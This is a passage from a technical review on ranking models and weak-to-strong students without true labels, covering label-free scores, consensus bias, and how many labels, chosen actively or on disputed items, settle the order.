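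A statistical model can estimate the judges' reliability together with the candidates' quality. In Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, the probability that judge k prefers candidate i to candidate j is

1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where s is a candidate's quality and γₖ is how sensitive the judge is to differences in quality. In simulations with judges of unequal sensitivity, treating them as equal biased the scores, and extra comparisons only made the confidence intervals narrower around the wrong values. But the model measures sensitivity relative to the ranking that it infers, so a group of judges with the same bias can look highly sensitive.

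Agreement between judges may also vary with the quality of what they judge. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three judges score the writing of 32 models on 100 tasks. The judges tended to agree less about the outputs of better models, with a ρ of −0.51 between a model's quality and the judges' agreement. The study measured agreement between judges rather than between candidates, so it does not show that the best candidates give unusual answers. It also measured quality by the judges' own average score, with no independent check.

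Part of the pattern could come from the narrow-spread effect described earlier, if a good model's outputs are all of similar quality.

Despite these disagreements, the three judges ranked the models almost identically, with an average ρ of 0.99. Their agreement does not make the ranking correct. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, judges praised a business plan for a tutoring company in China and missed that the government had banned that kind of business.

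### Agreement between two training seeds

A developer can also score a configuration by training it twice with different seeds and measuring how often the two students agree. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2022) found that the disagreement rate between two ordinary image classifiers trained with different seeds was close to their error rate on new data.

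This works if the seeds are collectively well calibrated, meaning that an answer chosen by 80% of seeds is right about 80% of the time. Suppose that on every yes/no item, 80% of seeds give one answer and 20% give the other. Two random seeds then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If the more common answer is right on 80% of items, average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 68%. If it is right on only 60% of items, accuracy falls to 56% but agreement stays at 68%.

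Weak-to-strong training can cause this kind of failure because both seeds learn from the same wrong labels. For example, two methods might use a supervisor that is right on 70% of items. Under the first, every student copies the supervisor exactly, so seed agreement is 100% and accuracy is 70%. Under the second, each student keeps 95% of the supervisor's right answers and corrects half of its errors, and different seeds depart from the supervisor independently. Accuracy is then 81.5% but agreement is about 78%, so ranking by seed agreement puts the worse method first.

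To choose a stopping point, the developer could compare the predictions of two students trained with different seeds at each checkpoint. Like agreement with the weak labels, this comparison should reveal when the students start to memorize random label errors, but not when both learn the supervisor's bias.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Another method, from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), compares agreement on two test sets, familiar data with labels and new data without. Models' accuracies on the two sets often lie close to a straight line after a suitable change of scale. When they do, the agreement rates of pairs of models tend to lie on nearly the same line. The developer can fit the line to agreement rates, which require no labels, and then use it to estimate each model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the familiar data.

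Converting accuracy on the familiar data into estimates for the new data adds little when the aim is to rank models, because a rising line keeps them in the same order. The agreement rates are mainly useful for checking whether that order is likely to hold on the new data. Even with a good linear fit, closely matched models can end up in the wrong order.

The method also requires true labels for the familiar data, which a weak-to-strong developer may not have. If people can label easy questions but not hard ones, the developer could check that agreement on easy and hard questions follows a clear line, then choose checkpoints or hyperparameters by accuracy on the easy questions. If the developer had only weak labels for the easy questions, the conversion would reproduce the ranking by weak-label agreement.

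Students that share a base model may not show the pattern. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that, among lightly fine-tuned copies of one model, random starting values for the output layer reliably produced the pattern, but changing the order of the training data or using different subsets did not. Weak-to-strong runs that differ only in data order may therefore be too similar for the method to work.

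### Students of one weak supervisor

Students with the same supervisor usually learn from the same labels and often start from the same pretrained model, so a consistent bias in the labels can lead all of them to make the same errors.

The two students compared earlier show how large the effect could be. With a supervisor that was right on 70% of items, student A had 78.5% accuracy and corrected 40% of the supervisor's errors, while student B had 73.9% and corrected 20%. Suppose the pool also contains a second student of type B, and that the students depart from the supervisor independently of each other. The two B students are both wrong on 19.3% of items, nearly three times the 6.8% expected if their errors were fully independent. They agree with each other on 86% of items but with student A on only 81%, so ranking by average agreement puts student A last even though it is the most accurate.

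In a large pool of mostly B students, the majority answer would match the supervisor's on almost every item. Consensus ranking would then be the same as ranking by weak-label agreement, which puts B above A.

Students might instead correct the same errors, since they share a base model. Suppose all B students correct the same 20% of the supervisor's errors, and student A corrects those and another 20%. The consensus is then right on 76% of items, more than the supervisor. But B's agreement with the consensus is still 7.4 points higher than A's, because A loses agreement on every additional error it corrects.

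If most of the pool were students like A and all made these corrections, the consensus would include the corrections and A would rank first. The order of the same two students therefore depends on which type is more common. A developer who trained 50 students with a poor method and five with a better one could end up ranking the poor method higher.

No published study appears to have measured how much shared errors distort consensus rankings of weak-to-strong students. Burns and colleagues showed that students copied errors, but not how often two students copied the same ones. Researchers with held-back labels could measure this overlap by counting the items both students get wrong and comparing that count with the number expected if their errors were independent.

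Using several supervisors should make the errors less alike, particularly if the supervisors come from different model families or were trained on different data. Each supervisor's students should have the same total weight in the vote, or the supervisor with the most students will dominate it. But with only three supervisors, two that share a bias can still outvote the third, as B and C outvoted A in the six-item example.

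## Which scores still rank correctly when the candidates were trained in different ways?

A developer who compares whole configurations has to rank students trained with different losses, learning rates and stopping points. These choices can change a student's confidence, predictions and features without changing its accuracy. The closest evidence on ranking such varied candidates comes from image classifiers in semi-supervised learning and domain adaptation. No label-free score worked everywhere. Selecting with the better scores typically lost two to six accuracy points when the candidates shared a training method, but often more than ten when the methods differed.

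In semi-supervised learning, the developer has a few correct labels and many unlabeled items. Many methods have the model label the unlabeled items and then train on those guesses, so it can learn to repeat its own mistakes. In domain adaptation, the developer has correct labels for one kind of data, the source (such as photographs), and wants a model that works on another kind, the target (such as drawings), without any labels for it.

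Ranking candidates is probably easier in both settings than in weak-to-strong training. The training labels are correct, so the candidates do not all learn the same supervisor's bias. Accuracies within a pool can also differ by 40 points or more, while weak-to-strong runs may be only a few points apart. The tasks have between four and 397 classes, compared with two in most weak-to-strong experiments.

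### A million checkpoints in domain adaptation

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trained classifiers with ten methods and 100 random hyperparameter settings per method, and saved 20 checkpoints from each run. They repeated this for 31 pairs of source and target data, using two versions of the features for 19 of the pairs, which produced 1,000,000 checkpoints.

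They tested 35 versions of eight scores, including entropy and the nuclear norm. The others included:

- Source accuracy, the share of source items that a checkpoint gets right. This requires source labels.
- Reweighted source loss, which gives more weight to source items that resemble the target data. This also requires source labels.
- Clustering agreement, which groups items with similar features and measures how closely the groups match the model's predicted classes. The measure is adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.
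- The silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the groups are.
- Soft neighborhood density, which is high when each item has many close neighbors in the model's features.

Because a developer keeps only the checkpoint with the highest score, the researchers used a weighted version of Spearman's ρ. They expressed each checkpoint's position in the two rankings as a fraction, with 1 for the top, and set

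weight = (the larger of its positions by score and by accuracy)²

Weighted ρ gives a weight of 1 to a checkpoint at the top of either ranking and 0.25 to one halfway up both. On one pair of datasets, entropy had an ordinary ρ of 0.85 but a weighted ρ of 0.25, because checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% had roughly the same score.

The table gives the average weighted ρ when all ten methods are in the same pool:

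| Score | Office31 and OfficeHome (18 pairs) | DomainNet126 (12 pairs) | Digits (1 pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 0.87 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Reweighted source loss | 0.81 | 0.60 | −0.44 |
| Clustering agreement, source and target items | 0.76 | 0.78 | −0.31 |
| Nuclear norm, target items | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Low entropy, target items | 0.44 | 0.65 | −0.39 |
| Silhouette, source and target items | 0.08 | 0.38 | −0.72 |
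| Soft neighborhood density | −0.84 | −0.93 | −0.78 |

Source accuracy did best on the office datasets, and the nuclear norm did best on DomainNet126 and the digits. On the digits, only four of the 35 versions had a positive correlation, and three of those were versions of the nuclear norm.

On DomainNet126, source accuracy ranked most checkpoints correctly but often put the original, unadapted model first. For example, when the DANN method was used to adapt from sketches to photographs, choosing a checkpoint by true labels gave 58.0% accuracy, while choosing by source accuracy gave 46.7%, about the same as the original model. Weak-label agreement has a similar bias because it ranks a perfect copy of the supervisor first.

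Clustering agreement depended heavily on which items were clustered. With target items alone, its average fell from 0.76 to −0.21 on the office datasets and from 0.78 to −0.46 on DomainNet126. It also depended on the training method, as the target-only version averaged 0.65 on the office datasets among checkpoints from MMD, a method that trains the model to give source and target items similar features. A weak-to-strong developer who has only one kind of data would have to use a version like the target-only one.

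The nuclear norm also varied between methods. On the office datasets, its average was 0.92 for one method but 0.43 for runs trained to maximize it. Training on the score may not be the main reason for the low average, since the average was also about 0.4 for at least two other methods.

Soft neighborhood density had a negative correlation on every pair. One known weakness is that the score is high when a model gives all items nearly the same features. Reversing the score might make it useful, but a developer would first need evidence that the correlation is also negative in weak-to-strong training.

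Musgrave and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a developer would lose by choosing checkpoints without target labels. The top five runs chosen by the best score for each training method were on average 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than the top five chosen with true labels. They needed true labels to identify the best score for each method, so a developer without those labels would probably lose more.

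### Averaging the ranks from several scores

If different scores work best on different datasets, a developer can combine several. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) computed seven scores for each hyperparameter setting on unlabeled validation items. They ranked the settings by each score and chose the setting with the best average rank.

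They tested this rule on six image datasets with two amounts of labels each, using five training methods, two pretrained models and two ways of fine-tuning. Each choice was between hyperparameter settings of the same method. The average regrets were:

| Rule | Average regret (points) |
|---|---|
| Best average rank | 2.6 |
| Clustering agreement (four versions) | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| Calinski–Harabasz index (separation of clusters) | 3.7 |
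| RankMe | 7.9 |
| Random pick | 8.9 |
| Nuclear norm | 12.0 |

RankMe is roughly the number of independent directions in which a model's features vary. It was only slightly better than a random pick.

Averaging the ranks beat the best single score by only 0.2 points, and the standard deviation of regret across cases was more than 4 points. The main advantage of averaging is that a developer doesn't have to know in advance which score is good. Picking one of the seven scores at random would give an average regret of about 5 points.

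However, four of the seven scores in the average are versions of clustering agreement and probably give similar rankings, so the average is likely to fail on tasks where clustering agreement fails.

The nuclear norm did worse than a random pick here, although it was the best of the 12 scores that Deng and colleagues tested. This is possibly because semi-supervised training often makes models confident on unlabeled items whether or not they are right. The two studies may also have used different versions of the score, since Zhang and colleagues list the nuclear norm among the scores computed from features, whereas Deng and colleagues computed it from predictions.

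Near-copies of a candidate, which are common in hyperparameter sweeps, can also distort rank averaging. Suppose one score ranks candidate A above B and another ranks B above A, so their average ranks are equal. If the developer adds a checkpoint just below A on both scores, B drops to third on the first score and A wins. Adding a near-copy of B instead would make B win. The developer can avoid this by putting the scores on fixed scales and averaging them instead of the ranks, but then the result depends on the scales.

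### ProgramSelectBench

*AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free selection on pools that mix training methods. The researchers had AI agents write complete semi-supervised training programs for the same six datasets. One group of agents received the mean of eight label-free scores as feedback on each program, and another received the program's accuracy on a small labeled validation set. The researchers also trained models with human-designed methods over a range of hyperparameters. The best agent-written program beat the best of these models in eight of 12 settings, but it was hard to identify without labels.

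The trained programs form a benchmark called ProgramSelectBench, which has 16,977 candidates and 35 selection tasks. Each combination of dataset, amount of labels and source of programs has one task, except for one that had too few labels for a validation set. Each task has a pool of 195 to 1,401 candidates. Each program appears three times, trained on different labeled examples each time, so there are about 5,700 different programs.

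The eight scores are the silhouette score, RankMe, the nuclear norm, soft neighborhood density and four versions of clustering agreement. The table shows the regret, in accuracy points, for two ways of combining scores. The researchers used average rank to choose among all the human-designed methods and their hyperparameters, and the mean score to choose among the programs from a single agent's search.

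| Dataset | Labels per class | Average rank, human-designed methods | Mean score, agent-written programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| DTD | 6 | 2.9 | 10.7 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 3 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| SUN397 | 6 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 1 | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| RESISC45 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Retinopathy (grades of eye disease) | 40 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Retinopathy | 80 | 42.7 | 18.6 |
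| CLEVR (counting objects) | 10 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| CLEVR | 20 | 20.3 | 3.2 |
| KITTI (distances in driving scenes) | 5 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| KITTI | 10 | 17.5 | 21.0 |
| *Average* | | *13.2* | *10.6* |

When Zhang and colleagues used rank averaging to choose hyperparameters for one method at a time, its average regret on these datasets was 2.6 points. Here, where the choice also included the method, it was 13.2. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the labeled examples and probably the combined scores differed. A pool with several methods may also have a wider range of accuracies, so a bad choice loses more. Even so, good results within one method do not guarantee good results across methods. Active selection, which uses a small number of true labels, usually had much lower regret than the individual label-free scores.

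The worst result was a regret of 42.7 points on Retinopathy with 80 labels per class. The best human-designed method averaged 54% accuracy there, which suggests that the chosen models were less accurate than random guessing among the five grades.

On Retinopathy and KITTI, the mean score could even be negatively correlated with accuracy, so programs with higher scores tended to be less accurate. Lin and colleagues calculated these correlations after pooling programs trained with different numbers of labels, which can distort them. But the regrets were also large among programs trained with the same number of labels.

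Class imbalance may explain some of the failures on Retinopathy. About 73% of the images in the public dataset show no disease, so a program that always predicted "no disease" would be right about 73% of the time. The best agent-written programs averaged 72% and 73%, far above any human-designed method. If they reached this accuracy by predicting "no disease" more often, scores that favor varied predictions would rank them too low.

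#### The same score on two pools

On CLEVR, three versions of clustering agreement had regrets of 0 and 3 points on the pools from agents that received validation accuracy as feedback, but 15 and 39 points on the pools from agents that received label-free scores. The best programs in the label-free pools averaged 43% and 53% accuracy, so a regret of 39 points suggests that the chosen program was barely better than guessing, which would be right 12.5% of the time.

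A likely reason is that the second group of agents had already searched for programs with high scores, and half of their feedback came from clustering agreement. A high score is weaker evidence of accuracy after such a search, as it is for students trained to maximize a label-free score. The pools also differed in size and content, which may have contributed.

### When candidates share the same features

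Some scores cannot distinguish certain programs. In the study by Lin and colleagues, agents often started from a pretrained image model, and some programs left its features unchanged. The best Retinopathy program compared each image's features with those of labeled images, without training a classifier, and adjusted the result to reflect the order of the disease grades.

RankMe and soft neighborhood density depend only on features, so two programs that use the same frozen features get the same score, even if one is far more accurate.

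Clustering agreement can differ between such programs because it also uses their predictions. But the clusters are the same for every program, so they are in effect a fixed set of labels. If the clusters don't match the true classes, the score can rank the programs wrongly, as agreement with a biased weak supervisor can.

Suppose a pretrained model's features divide 200 eye images into two clusters of 100, one for each camera used. Half of the eyes in each cluster are diseased. One program labels all images from the first camera as diseased and all others as healthy, so it has perfect clustering agreement but 50% accuracy. Another program labels half of each cluster as diseased and is right on 90% of the images from each camera, but its clustering agreement is about zero.

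RankMe would also give the same score to all weak-to-strong students that share a frozen base model and differ only in a final linear layer. If training changes the whole model, the students' features differ and RankMe could give them different scores, but its results in semi-supervised learning suggest that it would not rank them well.

### The spread of a probe's predictions

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) proposes a label-free rule for choosing a probe's hyperparameters. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. If the training questions are so easy that the model answers nearly all of them correctly, the probe learns to give every answer a high probability of being right.

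To avoid this, the researchers trained probes on versions of the model that they had made less reliable, either by randomly switching off some of its activations (dropout) or by making it unlearn some of its training. They then used these probes on the original model. They weakened the model by the amount that gave the probe's predictions on easy questions the highest variance.

They checked the rule by comparing the spread of each probe's predictions on 500 easy science questions with its Brier score on 100 hard ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the example they show, probes with more spread generally had lower Brier scores.

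Under this rule, the probe with dropout had a better Brier score on hard questions than an ordinary probe in 11 of 12 comparisons, but in six of the 12 it separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The Brier score improved mainly because the probe was less overconfident.

This evidence concerns ranking probes by the quality of their probabilities, so the rule may not work for ranking students by accuracy. High variance also does not guarantee good predictions. A probe that randomly assigned probability 0 to half the answers and 1 to the rest would have the highest possible variance but would be useless.

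### How the families compare

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. The rows use different measures and pools, so they do not show which family is best overall. Where the best and worst results come from different kinds of pool, the last column lists the best result's pool first.

| Score family | Main assumption | Best audited result | Worst audited result | Kind of pool |
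|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-label agreement | Students correct similar shares of the label errors | Same accuracy as stopping with clean labels | 21 points less accurate than stopping with clean labels | Checkpoints of image classifiers |
| Confidence | Candidates are equally overconfident | ρ = 0.91 | Weighted ρ = −0.39 | Varied image classifiers; domain adaptation |
| Dispersion | True classes are equally common | ρ = 0.92 | ρ = −0.55 | Varied image classifiers |
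| Nuclear norm | Confident and varied predictions are usually right | ρ = 0.98 | Average regret of 12.0 points (random pick: 8.9) | Varied image classifiers; hyperparameters in semi-supervised learning |
| Consistency (effective invariance) | Right answers survive harmless changes | ρ above 0.84 | ρ = 0.70 | Varied image classifiers |
| Agreement with other models | Candidates make different errors | ρ = 0.96 | ρ = −0.45 | Classifiers of programs; classifiers of digits |
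| Clustering agreement | Similar items belong to the same class | Regret of 0 points | Regret of 39 points | Agent-written semi-supervised programs |
| Feature measures (silhouette, neighborhood density) | Better-organized features give better answers | Average weighted ρ = 0.38 | Average weighted ρ = −0.93 | Domain adaptation |
| Source accuracy (requires source labels) | Models rank the same on source and target data | Average weighted ρ = 0.87 | Weighted ρ = −0.04 | Domain adaptation |
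| Average rank over several scores | Most of the scores rank the candidates correctly | Average regret of 2.6 points | Regret of 42.7 points | One semi-supervised method at a time; several methods together |

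## When is unlabeled data not enough, and how many labels settle the order?

Each score family in that table assumes something about the candidates or the data. A better score cannot always remove that assumption, because the same unlabeled data can fit two opposite orders equally well. The developer then needs true labels or outside knowledge to choose between them, but a few dozen labels may be enough if the developer picks the right items to label.

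### The part of the comparison that needs the truth

Suppose two students, s and t, predict numbers, and f is the true answer. Write ‖s‖² for the average squared prediction of s. Write ⟨f, s − t⟩ for the average, over all items, of the true answer multiplied by the difference between the two predictions. Expanding the squared errors gives

error of s − error of t = ‖s‖² − ‖t‖² − 2⟨f, s − t⟩

The developer can compute the first two terms from the students' predictions. Only the last term requires the true labels, and it is a single number for each pair of students.

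Li and Cai give an example in which this number decides everything. Each item has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The students can use u and z but not v, so they learn the u and z parts of their supervisor's labels and drop the v part. In world 1, the true answer is ½u + v. In world 2, it is −½u − v. The mean squared errors are:

| | Prediction | Error in world 1 | Error in world 2 |
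|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 2u + z + v | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | −2u + z − v | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student 1 | 2u + z | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student 2 | −2u + z | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student of both supervisors' average | z | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The items and predictions are identical in the two worlds, so every label-free score is too. But student 1 is better in world 1 and student 2 is better in world 2. Both students have an average squared prediction of 5, so the first two terms of the formula cancel. The last term is −4 in world 1 and +4 in world 2.

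A developer who cannot choose between the supervisors can still train a student on their average. That student has an error of 2.25 in either world, much lower than the error of either student trained on a single supervisor. The best weighting, which gives five-eighths of the weight to the better supervisor, would reduce the error only to 2.

The formula holds for any two predictors under squared error. Li and Cai's further results on choosing and weighting supervisors also assume that all students use the same linear learner, such as a final layer trained on a frozen representation. Fine-tuning the whole model, or tuning hyperparameters separately for each supervisor, breaks this assumption.

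### What knowledge about the supervisors can add

The developer can sometimes work out the missing number from how the supervisors were trained. Suppose each supervisor is the best linear fit to the true answers, one using only the length of a reply and the other only its number of spelling mistakes. The errors of a best fit are uncorrelated with its predictions, so the average of truth times prediction equals the average squared prediction, which the developer can compute without labels. If the students can represent both features, they copy their supervisors exactly, and the supervisor with the larger average squared prediction produces the better student.

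Li and Cai give a general condition for recovering the order of the students when the supervisors' training rules are known linear operations. Some patterns in the true answers may not affect any supervisor's predictions. The order is certain to be recoverable only if these patterns contribute equally to every student's predictions. Otherwise, a change in these patterns would change the differences between the students' errors.

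A second kind of knowledge is about the supervisors' errors. Suppose each supervisor's prediction is a scaled copy of the truth plus an error that is uncorrelated with the predictions of the other supervisors' students. A bias shared by several supervisors would violate this assumption. If it holds and there are at least three supervisors, unlabeled data provide everything needed for the comparison except one common factor. The developer needs labels only to estimate that factor, however many supervisors there are.

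Unlabeled data cannot confirm either kind of knowledge. Li and Cai also treat the training equations as unknown when the supervisors are language models, so most weak-to-strong developers will need labels.

### What determines the number of labels

A developer can estimate the missing term by labeling a random sample of items and averaging the product of the true answer and the difference in predictions. In world 1, this product is 6 or −2 with equal probability, and a positive average correctly ranks student 1 higher. Eleven labels give the right order about 97% of the time.

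The unlabeled data still help because they determine the first two terms. Comparing the students' squared errors on the labeled items alone would require about 22 labels for 95% reliability, twice as many as the averaging method needs.

With more supervisors, Li and Cai bound the expected regret of the chosen weighting:

expected regret ≤ v²d / n

Here n is the number of labels, and v² is an upper bound on the average squared size of the part of the labels that the developer cannot already predict. d measures how many independent differences between the students remain unknown. If the developer knows nothing about the supervisors, d is at most the number of supervisors minus one. If v² is 1 and there are ten supervisors, 300 labels guarantee an expected regret of at most 0.03. If the developer's knowledge reduced d from 9 to 3 without changing v², 100 labels would give the same guarantee.

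The bound does not include the size of the student's representation, d, but in simulations regret rose almost exactly in proportion to it. Regret also rose with the number of supervisors. For a fixed number of labels, going from 2 to 512 supervisors increased regret about 14-fold when one supervisor was best on its own, and 511-fold when the best choice was a mixture of all of them.

Labeling a random sample of items can miss the few on which two students differ. If they differ on only 1% of items, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them.

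### Labeling only the disagreements

When two students are compared on classification accuracy, only the items they disagree on can separate them, because an item on which they give the same answer adds equally to both accuracies. In a two-class task, exactly one student is right on each disputed item, but without labels we can't tell which.

Suppose two students disagree on 8% of items and the better one is right on 60% of those. It wins 4.8% of all items and loses 3.2%, so the accuracy gap is 1.6 points. Write r for the share of disputed items on which the better student is right, and δ for 2r − 1. The number of labels needed to order the students correctly with 95% probability is approximately

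labels on disputed items = 2.7 × (1 − δ²) / δ²

With r = 0.6, this gives 65 labels. A developer who labeled random items would need about 800, because only one in 12 or 13 would be disputed.

| Disputed items the better student gets right | Accuracy gap | Labels on disputed items | Labels on random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.8 points | about 270 | about 3,400 |
| 60% | 1.6 points | about 65 | about 800 |
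| 70% | 3.2 points | about 15 | about 200 |

Labeling only disputed items saves more labels when the students are similar. If they disagreed on only 2% of items, 65 labels on disputed items would still be enough at r = 0.6, but random labeling would take more than 3,000. With more than two classes, both students can be wrong on a disputed item, and labels on such items do not help rank the students.

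The same method can correct a ranking that the supervisor's labels have reversed. In the earlier example, student A was 4.6 points more accurate than student B but agreed with their supervisor less often. If each student's disagreements with the supervisor are independent of the other's, the students disagree with each other on about 19% of items, and A is right on 62% of those. Labeling about 40 of these items would rank A first with 95% probability.

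Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, tested the principle on 108 pools of four or eight simple classifiers, using nine datasets. Labeling every item on which at least two classifiers disagreed was enough to identify the most accurate one in every pool. These items made up 21% of the test data on average.

Labeling only the items on which students disagree is not enough to choose a model that will answer only when it is confident. Two students can give identical answers but be most confident about different ones. If both are wrong on an item, the more confident student is more likely to answer it, so the developer needs the label even though the students agree. When Kuboyama used a measure that penalizes confident errors more heavily, labels on disputed items did not settle the choice in any pool. Even the smallest sufficient set of labels, found with hindsight, averaged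 more than half of the test data.

### Active model selection

With many candidates, almost every difficult item may be disputed by some pair. Active model selection methods decide which item to label next. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, propose a method called CODA, which works as follows:

1. Combine all the candidates' predictions into a consensus, and use it to make a first estimate of how often each candidate confuses each pair of classes.
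2. Calculate the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
3. Find the item whose label is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate the most.
4. Ask a person for that label, update the estimates and repeat from step 2.

On 26 image and text tasks, CODA found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. On 18 of the tasks, it had lower total regret over the first 100 labels than any of the five other methods tested.

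CODA also did much worse than random labeling on two tasks. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, its total regret was 6.1 times as high. CODA underestimated how unbalanced the classes were, and after about 70 labels it chose a model that gave every item the same answer. On CivilComments, a test of detecting toxic comments, its regret was 2.3 times as high as random labeling's.

When all the students were trained by the same weak supervisor, CODA could start with the bias described earlier for consensus rankings, and it would then need labels to overcome it. No experiment has tested this with CODA.

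#### Results on ProgramSelectBench

Lin and colleagues tested CODA, random labeling and three other approaches on the mixed pools of semi-supervised programs in ProgramSelectBench. As mentioned earlier, these approaches had much lower regret than the label-free scores, and they needed at most 25 labels. Random labeling had the lowest average regret of the five on the pools of human-designed methods.

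Random labeling probably did well because the programs differed so much in accuracy. If two weak-to-strong students disagree on 8% of items, 25 random labels include only two disputed items on average. If the better student is right on 60% of disputed items, a developer who uses those 25 labels and breaks ties with a coin toss will rank the students correctly only about 60% of the time. Using all 25 labels on disputed items raises this to 85%.

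More labels did not always help. On one pool of programs for grading eye disease, CODA and another method, ModelSelector, both found the best program with fewer than 25 labels, but after 40 labels they switched to one with 30% worse accuracy. Results from random labeling varied more from run to run than ModelSelector's, with an average standard deviation in final regret of 3.8 points versus 1.7.

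Labels used for selection are not available for training. Lin and colleagues compared two ways of using the same labels: training on all of them and selecting with a label-free score, or training on half and selecting with the other half. The table shows how many points final accuracy changed when half the labels were kept for selection. Active Testing and VMA choose items at random, with higher probabilities for those expected to most improve the estimates of the models' errors.

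| Selection method | DTD | SUN397 | RESISC45 | Retinopathy | CLEVR | KITTI | *Average* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeling | −4.7 | −0.8 | −3.5 | +26.1 | −5.8 | +10.0 | *+3.6* |
| Active Testing | −2.4 | −1.2 | −2.6 | +25.6 | −5.4 | +10.5 | *+4.1* |
| VMA | −1.9 | −1.5 | −7.7 | +26.1 | −4.5 | +14.4 | *+4.2* |
| CODA | −2.5 | −2.1 | −0.9 | +21.2 | −29.1 | +14.6 | *+0.2* |
| ModelSelector | −2.3 | −0.9 | −13.2 | +18.7 | −2.1 | 0.0 | *0.0* |

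Splitting the labels raised accuracy by up to 26 points on Retinopathy and up to 15 on KITTI, two datasets where the label-free score was a poor guide. On the other four datasets, splitting always lowered accuracy, mostly by less than 6 points, although CODA lost 29 on CLEVR. A developer would not know in advance which kind of dataset they had, so the more consistent methods look like a reasonable precaution against a large failure.

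### Checking the chosen student

Labels on disputed items can rank students, but they do not measure the students' overall accuracy, because disputed items tend to be harder than average. A developer who also needs to know whether the chosen student is good enough to release should label a random sample.

Choosing the student with the best result on a small sample also favors students that scored well by chance. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, recommend setting an acceptable error rate and testing whether each candidate meets it, while limiting the probability of approving one that doesn't.

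Suppose a developer has 400 random labels and wants 95% confidence that a student's error rate is below 25%. With a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), a single student passes if its measured error is at most 18.9%. If the developer tests 20 students and divides the permitted 5% risk equally among them, each needs a measured error of at most 16.3% to pass.

Farzaneh and Simeone also discuss combining a few true labels with many automatic ones. The developer scores the students on all items with the automatic labels, then uses the true labels to estimate and correct the resulting bias. The automatic labels could be weak labels, but these help only if they are accurate enough on disputed items.

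In a two-class task, the simplest form of this correction reduces the number of true labels needed only if the supervisor is right on more than about three-quarters of the disputed items. For students A and B above, the supervisor is right on 29% of them, so the correction would more than double that number.

### Labels from another dataset

If labels for the target task are too expensive, a developer can rank the candidates on a similar dataset that already has labels. Sun, Hou and colleagues tested this in *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments* (2021) for person re-identification, the task of finding the same person in images from different cameras. They ranked 280 models, ten saved versions of each of 28 methods.

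The results depended heavily on the proxy dataset. Across four combinations of training and target data, ρ between the proxy ranking and the true ranking ranged from −0.17 to 0.96. Test images from the models' own training dataset were among the worst proxies, with ρ between −0.17 and 0.34, possibly because some models had overfitted to that dataset. In one case, choosing the model that scored best on those images lost 5.5 points on the target data.

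Proxies with images more like the target's worked better. In one comparison, ranking quality had a correlation of −0.88 with a standard measure of distance between image collections. Sun and colleagues therefore built proxies by sampling from several datasets, favoring images similar to the target's. These proxies had a ρ of 0.86 to 0.95, or 0.88 to 0.96 when the researchers also matched images to each target camera.

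Similarity of inputs may be a weaker guide for language tasks, because two sets of chat replies could look alike while people judge one for accuracy and the other for tone. In classification, the proxy also needs the same classes as the target. Kay and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy on one distribution strongly predicted accuracy on another, and others in which the two were unrelated or negatively correlated. They conclude that a validation set from a different distribution is not reliable in general.

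### Labels from an easier task

People may be able to label easy questions even when they cannot answer the hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used such labels to train probes on a language model's activations. The easy task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. The harder tasks included checking solutions to math problems and detecting malicious computer commands.

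For malicious commands, how well the easy labels worked depended on the model. A probe trained on the number statements had an AUC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with Llama 3.1 8B. An unsupervised probe trained on a balanced set of commands could reach 0.75 with the 8B model.

Canavan and colleagues also used the easy labels to weight as many as 256 candidate probes. Their formula gives a probe with an AUC of 0.9 on the easy task about 20 times the weight of one with an AUC of 0.6. This helps only if the probes that do well on the easy task also tend to do well on the hard one. The weighted combinations sometimes beat other methods, but not reliably. The researchers did not measure how closely the probes' order on the easy task matched their order on the hard one.

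A developer with labels at several levels of difficulty could measure this directly by ranking the students on easy questions and checking that ranking on medium ones. If ρ is already low there, the ranking is unlikely to hold for hard questions. A high ρ would be encouraging, but the supervisor might still have a bias that appears only on questions people cannot check.

### When nobody can supply reliable labels

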